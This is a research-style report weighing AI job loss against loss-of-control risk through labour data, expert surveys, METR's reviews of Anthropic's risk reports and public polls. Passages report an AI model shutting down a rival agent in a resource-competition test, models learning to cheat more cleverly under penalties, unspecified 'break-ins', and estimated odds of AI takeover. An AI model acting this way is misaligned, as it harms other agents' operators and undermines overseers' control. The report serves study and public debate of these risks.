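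AI can help with most jobs that people can do from home, so its effect on employment is hard to separate from that of remote work. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that the apparent effect of AI shrinks considerably once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used nearly the same method with payroll data and found that the effect did not shrink considerably. They also found that young workers' employment lagged even in AI-exposed occupations that people can't do remotely, such as bank teller. Remote work therefore probably explains some of the decline, but not all of it.

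Employers' explanations for layoffs do not settle whether AI caused them, because employers have reasons to misstate its role. Blaming AI makes a chief executive sound more forward-looking than blaming falling sales or past overhiring. Other employers may hide AI's role to avoid bad publicity. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, thinks AI has been a scapegoat, since until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. However, he invests in technology companies and has his own reasons to play down the harm. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) also argues that talk of AI helped to justify layoffs in a job market that was weak anyway.

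Workers are not much better placed to know whether AI took their jobs. They may only be repeating what a manager told them, or they may have lost work to AI without realising it. KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports a survey in which 47 per cent of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field, but a graduate with 400 rejected applications can't know why each employer said no.

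Comparing firms that adopt AI with similar firms that don't can be misleading, because firms choose whether to adopt it. A growing company may buy AI and hire people because business is good, while a struggling one may buy AI to cut costs it would have cut anyway. Firms that use AI can also take customers from rivals that don't, so the jobs disappear at the rivals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't identify individual firms in their data, so they compared states. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19 per cent in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states where its use is only beginning. This fits AI being responsible, but states that use AI heavily may also have more of the technology firms that overhired.

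### What mass displacement would look like

Amodei predicted that employers would cut hiring before they cut staff. The fall in hiring of young people fits that prediction, but employers also hire less in an ordinary slowdown, so layoffs will not necessarily follow.

If AI were displacing workers on a large scale, the clearest sign would be records showing more people losing jobs in exposed occupations, including people in their forties and fifties, whose experience has so far seemed to protect them. Total employment in those occupations would fall instead of growing slowly. Unemployment would rise well above the 4.1 per cent that KERA News gives for all US workers in June 2026, unless people quickly found other work or stopped looking. In that case, the damage would appear as lower pay or a smaller workforce.

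A recession could produce most of these signs too, but output would help distinguish its effects from those of AI, because firms in a recession cut staff when they are selling less. If insurers were processing as many claims as before with half the clerks, and those that had automated the most had made the biggest cuts, AI would be the likely cause. The evidence would be stronger still if household surveys, tax records and payroll data all showed the same pattern, which they currently do not.

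Mass dismissals would probably appear in monthly payroll data fairly soon, but a slower harm would be easier to miss. Brynjolfsson told The Washington Post, as The Indian Express reports, that he worries about a labour market that keeps its overall level of employment while "quietly closing the on-ramp for people starting their careers". Without entry-level jobs, firms would also eventually run short of experienced staff, because the senior workers whom AI now seems to complement all learned their jobs by starting as juniors.

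## What experts and forecasters expect

Payroll records show how jobs have already changed, but there are no records of people permanently losing control of an AI. Forecasts of either risk more than a few years ahead depend on judgement, so researchers have asked AI specialists, economists and skilled forecasters for estimates.

### What AI researchers answered in 2023

The largest survey on catastrophe comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them replied, about 15 per cent. One question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that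 the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers between 0 and 70 per cent.

The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. If six of ten people say 2 per cent and four say 40 per cent, the median is 2 per cent and the mean is about 17 per cent. Headlines that give 5 per cent as the field's view leave out how divided the field is.

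Grace and colleagues also put different versions of the question to different respondents.

| Version of the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment, with no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the median estimate doubled when the question mentioned control, perhaps because respondents then pictured a specific scenario. People also favour round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

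*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 per cent. The share was 38 per cent when the question assumed AI that outperforms people at every task, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). This was the lowest share, even though one would expect that assumption to raise the risk. The question also had respondents divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have reminded them of the good ones.

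### The gap between specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament on existential risks from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in various dangers. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and 2.1 per cent. Unlike the AI Impacts question, these questions covered only deaths and left out a future in which people survive but no longer hold power.

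*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most superforecasters earned the title in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and that their advantage persisted over several years. That record is better evidence of skill than fame or confidence. But the tournament questions were mostly about events within a year or so, such as elections and wars, that have many precedents. Nobody knows how well the skill carries over to an unprecedented event.

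### A survey that compared 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about both worries. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, the specialists divided 100 per cent among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

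If companies and governments added no new safeguards, the average estimated chance of a catastrophe from misalignment was about 17 per cent. With practical, cost-effective measures, it fell to 9 per cent. Even with such measures, the estimate for inequality and unemployment was 11 per cent. The estimates were highest for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm, at 12 per cent each.

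"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. If 1.25 million workers, less than 1 per cent of the American workforce, each lost $80,000 a year in pay, the financial loss would reach that threshold within a year. Misaligned agents could also reach it by disrupting banks for a few days, after which engineers might shut them down. Permanent loss of control over AI would be far worse but would fall in the same category, so specialists do not necessarily think job loss is the greater danger.

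The categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues classed deception and self-copying under dangerous capabilities, so the misalignment figure doesn't cover all of the risk of losing control. Different people also rated the two risks. About 125 of the panel claimed expertise in misalignment and 66 in inequality and job quality, and people may specialise in a danger because they already think it serious. When the whole panel chose the three risks that worried them most, even the top choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew only 26.8 per cent.

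Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures for 2030, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. Those tournaments used a threshold of about 800 million deaths, and this definition accounts for much of the difference.

### When AI might outdo professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel on AI. Its survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026 defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming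 that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

News reports tend to drop the assumption. Someone who held the median expert's views would give the following chance of such a system by 2050:

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25 per cent chance that this would happen by 2039, which works out at 20 per cent without that assumption. That is a high chance of such an enormous change within 13 years. But the panel was estimating what AI will be able to do, and employers might take years to act on it.

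Forecast dates for automation depend on the wording of the question at least as much as estimates of the probability of catastrophe do. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the corresponding date was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close because occupations consist of tasks.

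The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts and 5,410 members of the public in the second half of 2024 and published the results in 2025. It found that 64 per cent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39 per cent of the experts. Only 19 per cent of the experts expected more jobs, but 73 per cent thought AI would improve how people do their jobs, compared with 23 per cent of the public.

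Experts were still generally optimistic in newer research. Pew found that 56 per cent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, and the Forecasting Research Institute found 57.5 per cent in 2026. Among the public, the figures were 17 and 42 per cent. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in under two years, given how many other polls have found Americans uneasy about AI. Part of the difference is probably because Pew let people answer that the effects would be equally good and bad, and many did.

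Pew's experts work on AI, and people who know what a system can do may not know how employers will respond, so it helps to ask economists separately. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) did this between October 2025 and February 2026, when it surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. Economists also disagree among themselves. McCrory is calm, while Korinek describes scenarios in which wages collapse.

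### METR's judgement of Anthropic's models

A company can ask outside specialists to check its reasoning about particular models, rather than asking many people about AI in general. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low", partly because of Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in deliberately extreme tests. In an experiment where agents competed for resources, it shut down a rival.

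In an October review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk had been low as of July. They believed this mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

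A risk that is low because models are limited will not stay low as they improve, unless safeguards improve too. METR's judgement will therefore go out of date quickly, and Anthropic has trained stronger models since July.

METR has been harder to convince that the risk from automated research is low. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was "very low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

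The October review was fairly brief, and Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. For the November review, METR saw much more than it could publish. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Because METR does have a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, its criticisms are more credible and its reassurances somewhat less so.

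### Who answers these surveys

A low response rate matters if the people who reply differ from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience nearly the same question about extinction or disempowerment that Grace and colleagues had used. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical, and their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the surveyed researchers' figure.

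Specialist surveys may have a milder version of this problem. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 20 per cent completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. This probably over-represents people who are worried, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The direction of any bias is harder to guess in Grace and colleagues' survey, because people who choose to build AI may be more optimistic about it than most.

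Agreement can also be misleading. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8, a far narrower range than among researchers. In 88 per cent of the answers, the most likely cause was loss of control. But 18 per cent of the explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the answers probably reflect an average of what people had written, and they should not count as 241 more opinions.

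Organisers can also misreport what respondents meant. In an early survey of its panel, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later say that each description fitted best. It then reported the answers as probabilities, but someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after readers noticed the error, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

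### Checking forecasts against events

Forecasters can learn whether they are any good at predicting rain, because it rains often. Extinction offers no such feedback. Suppose AI has not wiped out humanity by 2100. A superforecaster who gave it a 0.38 per cent chance will have done better than a specialist who said 3 per cent, but only by a factor of

$$\frac{1-0.0038}{1-0.03} \approx 1.03$$

Humanity's survival would be almost no evidence about which forecasters had judged the risk correctly, and if humanity died out, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

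Predictions about AI progress are easier to check, and many have been too cautious. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached it in July 2025. When the 2026 panel began, the longest software task that an AI could complete 80 per cent of the time took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

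People close to the work have also underestimated AI progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research substantially, and Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But forecasters have also erred in the other direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that several researchers known for expecting AGI soon moved their dates later during 2025, and that two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier again in 2026.

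People who correctly predict the speed of AI progress may still be wrong about its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and how much existential risk they expected. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to such seemingly precise probabilities and recommends examining specific routes to disaster. Its writers admit they have no expertise in AI, but the advice is sound because a single number doesn't show which step a forecaster doubts.

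### Whether money distorts the estimates

Anthropic's prospectus for investors warned that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity", according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). Companies list every danger they can think of in such documents to keep shareholders from later suing them for leaving something out, so the warning doesn't necessarily show that Anthropic expects this to happen.

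AI company employees who own shares could gain from either alarming or reassuring forecasts. Alarming forecasts make the product sound powerful, though they invite regulation, while reassuring ones keep regulators away. Safety researchers also have an interest, since their funding depends on the danger seeming real. These interests are good reasons to discount any one person's estimate, but they can't explain the high figures from Saeri and colleagues' panel, where only nine people said they worked for a leading AI company.

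### Why the experts still disagree

In 2026, superforecasters gave a median date for AI that outperforms professionals that was three years earlier than the experts' date, so their low risk estimates do not seem to come from expecting AI to stay weak. Their answers on Carlsmith's conditions fit this, since they differed most from his on whether damage would grow until people were powerless. The main disagreement is about whether people could correct such a system in time.

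Two researchers drew opposite conclusions on that point from the same break-ins. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues that training produces models that pursue high scores. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly, and no available remedy is reliable yet. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high with realistic policies.

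Acemoglu also blames training that pursues crude measures of success. But in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), he sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. He recommends simpler measures and AI for narrower purposes. He and Christiano disagree less than it appears, because Christiano assumes that companies rush when he gives even odds, while Acemoglu assumes that they improve. They still differ over how hard the improvement would be, and the laboratory evidence on that is mixed.

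Some of the apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as suggesting a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and elsewhere as putting the existential threat above 50 per cent. The larger figure has no deadline, so the two may be compatible.

People also reason from different evidence. Some point out that predicted catastrophes have rarely happened and that humanity has survived every new technology, while others look at how the systems work and note that nobody can reliably set a model's goals. Few observations in the next year or two would force either group to change its approach.

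Organised debate has done little to bring their views closer. Participants in the 2022 tournament could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues then picked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and had them spend eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20 per cent, and the other group's was about 0.1 per cent. Their estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, so part of their dispute was about timing.

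Events may be more persuasive. In 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, about halving the gap between them. The scale doesn't measure danger, so the superforecasters may be no more afraid than before. But Mother Jones reports that some observers who had doubted the more extreme warnings partly changed their minds in the autumn of 2026, and that METR's measurements at Anthropic were the most influential new evidence. Most people who fear an AI takeover still think it is more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

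## What the public fears most, and whether one fear displaces the other

Public opinion may affect what governments do about either danger, because politicians answer to voters more than to forecasters. Polls show that many Americans worry both about AI taking jobs and about people losing control of it, but which worry ranks higher depends on how the pollster asks.

### How the question changes the ranking

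People rate the two worries about equally when asked about each one separately. In late September 2026, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 American adults how important various government aims on AI were. About 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, the television station KSAT reported. Only about half gave promoting innovation the same rating.

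People can call every aim on a list important without having to choose between them, so we can learn little about their priorities from a tie of this kind. A truck driver in rural Minnesota told the AP that his main worry was jobs, including his own, and that he could picture driverless trucks on the motorway day and night. He also brought up the *Terminator* films, but said he had no way of controlling how AI would turn out. He might well rate both aims as very important, though job loss plainly worries him more.

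Job loss ranks above human extinction when people judge how big each risk is. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 65 per cent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. Most people presumably took "high risk" to mean "likely", so the answers don't show which outcome they would mind more.

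Anthropic (2026) also found job loss well ahead in a much larger survey. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for it in November and December 2025. Respondents read a list of 20 possible harms, flagged those that concerned them personally, and rated how worried they were. Job loss worried 64 per cent and came first in every state. A rogue AI that destroys civilisation came last, at 27 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*.

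Anthropic included anyone at least somewhat worried about job loss in the 64 per cent, whether or not it was their greatest fear. People could flag all 20 harms, so someone mildly uneasy about jobs and terrified of rogue AI would count once towards each figure.

The 27 per cent also seems to conflict with Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reported in September that 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Some of the gap may reflect a real change in opinion, since the polls were about ten months apart. But Quinnipiac asked about something AI "could potentially" do, without specifying how, while Anthropic's respondents had to pick rogue AI from a long list of more familiar problems.

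Many of Quinnipiac's respondents were probably thinking of misuse. Asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. At least 40 per cent of adults were therefore concerned about human survival but did not consider agents the greater danger. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that most Americans worry that AI will harm people on its own, and even more worry that people will use it to harm others.

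The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) describes a poll in which voters had to say whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control. They leaned towards the economy. Economic disruption covers more than lost jobs, but job displacement was also voters' second-biggest worry about AI, after whether they could trust the models.

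The results of forced-choice polls depend heavily on the options offered. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which only 21 per cent of people chose job loss as their main concern about AI, while 29 per cent chose higher electricity costs and 24 per cent chose blackouts. Offering two answers about electricity increases the number of people who choose it as their main concern.

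| Poll | Before or after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026 | What people had to do | Jobs or the economy | Loss of control or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before | Flag and rate any of 20 harms | 64% worried | 27% worried |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Published six days after | Choose one of two | Chosen more often | Chosen less often |
| AP-NORC | After | Rate aims for the government | About 8 in 10 | About 8 in 10 |
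| ABC/Post/Ipsos | After | Rate the size of each risk | 65% "high risk" | 33% "high risk" |

These questions about rogue machines and extinction don't cover passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI. Far more people worry about the nearest equivalents. In the ABC poll, 62 per cent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, almost as many as saw a high risk of job losses. In Anthropic's survey, 56 per cent worried about becoming unable to think for themselves, the second most common fear. Both questions are only loosely related to passive loss of control, because they concern individual minds more than who runs companies and governments. Still, the public seems to find dependence on AI much more believable than an AI rebellion.

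### Why so few voters make AI a priority

A worry can be common and still have little effect on how people vote. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June, before the July break-ins. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues.

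A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably end humanity but did not treat it as a priority. About 2 per cent thought so and did treat it as a priority, which is roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5 per cent treated AI as a priority. The figures are rounded, but they suggest that expecting extinction makes almost no difference to whether a voter treats AI as a priority.

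These voters may still care about the danger. Someone who can choose only two issues may pick prices and health care, where it is clearer what a government could do. Others may have said "likely" without being sure enough to bet money on it. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. He compares it to the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. Polls had shown that the decision would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans.

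The ranking also understates fear about jobs, because people who think AI will take their job can name unemployment or the economy as their top issue. People afraid of losing control of AI have no other obvious category to choose. A low rank for AI is therefore better evidence that few voters prioritize loss of control than that few prioritize job loss.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found a similar pattern when they surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. In June 2025, 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. But people ranked AI itself as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

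Even the fear of job loss is often about other people's jobs. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), which surveyed 2,000 UK adults that April, found that 57 per cent expected AI to destroy far more jobs than it creates and cause widespread unemployment, and 22 per cent thought this would happen fast enough to cause civil unrest. Yet 55 per cent of workers were not worried that AI would replace them, while 38 per cent were. That many people expect unemployment to affect others may be one reason the issue changes so few votes.

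### How opinion has changed since 2021

The longest comparison comes from the Pew Research Center. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report how many Americans feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Aged 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |

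Almost all of the overall rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT spread and the first open letters appeared. Since then, concern has stayed level among adults overall but climbed among young adults, the group whose hiring has weakened in jobs exposed to AI. Respondents weren't asked what they were concerned about, so the table can't show whether jobs are the reason.

Other questions show directly that fear for jobs has grown. Pew found that the share of adults expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026, and from 61 to 73 per cent among those under 30. Gallup (2026) found a rise from 73 to 79 per cent in a year. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70 per cent of Americans expected fewer job opportunities, 14 points more than a year earlier (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). The July break-ins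 can't explain the increases in the Pew and Quinnipiac surveys, which came before them.

It is much harder to tell how the break-ins affected the fear of losing control, because the March and September polls asked different questions. In March, YouGov found 41 per cent of Americans concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, *would* cause the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent in September came from a question about what AI *could* do.

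A fairer comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share who expected more harm barely changed, going from 55 to 53 per cent. But because the question is about daily life, the answers might not reflect a new fear of rogue agents among people who still find chatbots useful at work.

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports that the share of Americans who think AI is having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest since Reuters and Ipsos first asked in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 4 points. Both polls came after OpenAI's disclosure, so even a real increase would have more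 to do with the warnings AI executives and researchers gave in September than with the disclosure.

Polls about extinction don't show a surge either. In June, 27 per cent of registered voters called it likely. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that in mid-September, 17 per cent of adults told Politico's pollsters that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20 per cent saw a significant risk, a total of 37 per cent. The ABC poll's figure for October was 33 per cent. The wording and samples differ so much that these numbers are compatible with a modest rise or with none. To measure the effect of the break-ins, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question about losing control in, say, June and August.

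YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that since 2023 concern about AI ending humanity has risen from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44. Trump's dismissal of the danger may have kept concern from rising among conservatives, though the figures don't establish the cause. Fear of job loss is less partisan. It was the top worry in both parties in Anthropic's survey, shared by 67 per cent of Democrats and 62 per cent of Republicans. A campaign about job loss therefore starts with bipartisan support, which a campaign about extinction may be losing.

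### The complaint that extinction talk is a distraction

Some critics think it is harmful to warn people about extinction at all. In March 2023, Bender, Gebru and their named co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper published a reply to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. They objected that the letter focused on imagined future machines and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. The editors of *Nature* took a similar position in June. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that disputes their view, quotes their advice to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

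A UK House of Lords committee later took a similar view. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

Critics also suspect that companies talk about the dangers of future systems because it may help them avoid questions about their present ones. This suspicion is a reason to watch what companies lobby for, but it doesn't show that the tactic works.

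The complaint that warnings about extinction distract from present harms combines several claims, any of which could be true without the others. Readers may worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction. Editors may replace stories about biased software with stories about doom. Foundations may move grants to extinction risk, and lawmakers may use up their hearings on it.

### Three experiments on readers

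Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks distracts people from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

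Each experiment randomly divided people into four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Another read five about AI's present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines as if they were all from The New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

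Participants then rated catastrophic risks, immediate harms and benefits. In Study 1, they rated whether AI was likely to cause each outcome or capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this mixed up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures.

The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

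| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Five of the six differences go against the distraction argument. Reading about catastrophe may have made people slightly more worried about AI in general, though only the +0.18 difference is clearly more than chance.

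The −0.42 is the one result that supports the critics. Taken alone, it would count as statistically significant. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold one would expect

$$69 \times 0.05 \approx 3.5$$

of them to look significant even if no headline had any effect. After a correction for this, the −0.42 falls just short of significance. It also failed to reappear in the larger Study 3, whose results leave room for a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale but not for one of 0.4. If reading these headlines distracts people at all, the effect on a given reader is probably small.

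People in Study 3 also rated immediate harms, including job losses, bias and misinformation, as more likely than catastrophic ones, but rated both about the same for impact. A threat to humanity's survival ought to score far higher than biased software, so perhaps people didn't take the scenario literally, or a ten-point scale gave them too little room to say how much worse it would be.

The experiments have two weaknesses as a test of distraction. First, Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction argument with separate ratings of each danger, which let people express more concern about one without expressing less about the other. The first two studies also included rankings, which do force a choice, but the test didn't rely on them. Second, by 2024 everyone in the control group had lived through more than a year of public warnings about extinction. The experiments therefore measured the effect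 of five more headlines, which may be much smaller than the effect of the earlier warnings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes puts the finding more carefully than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

In polls, too, fears about job loss and about AI itself seem to go together. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about AI in other respects. If one fear crowded out the other, people might divide into those afraid for their jobs and those afraid of the machines.

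### Which warnings people find most persuasive

The same question matters to campaigners, who have to choose what to talk about. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, who want stronger regulation of AI, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

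A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times they saw it. If 100 people saw a message, and 40 picked it as most compelling and 15 as least, it would score 0.25. This method avoids the main problem with ordinary scales, which is that people can rate everything highly.

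The theme of jobs scored highest, the theme of children also scored well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

The researchers attribute the low ranking of extinction warnings to psychology, saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers nobody has experienced. The message test didn't check any of these explanations. A simpler possible explanation is that people find extinction less likely than job loss. The wording could also have affected the results, since each theme had only three messages. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole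 mental health theme. Something also has to come last in a forced choice, so the test doesn't show that warnings about extinction have no effect.

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigning on jobs, but their focus groups also raise doubt about whether people who find that message compelling would write to a representative about it. Participants cared deeply about work but rarely connected the risk to jobs with politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

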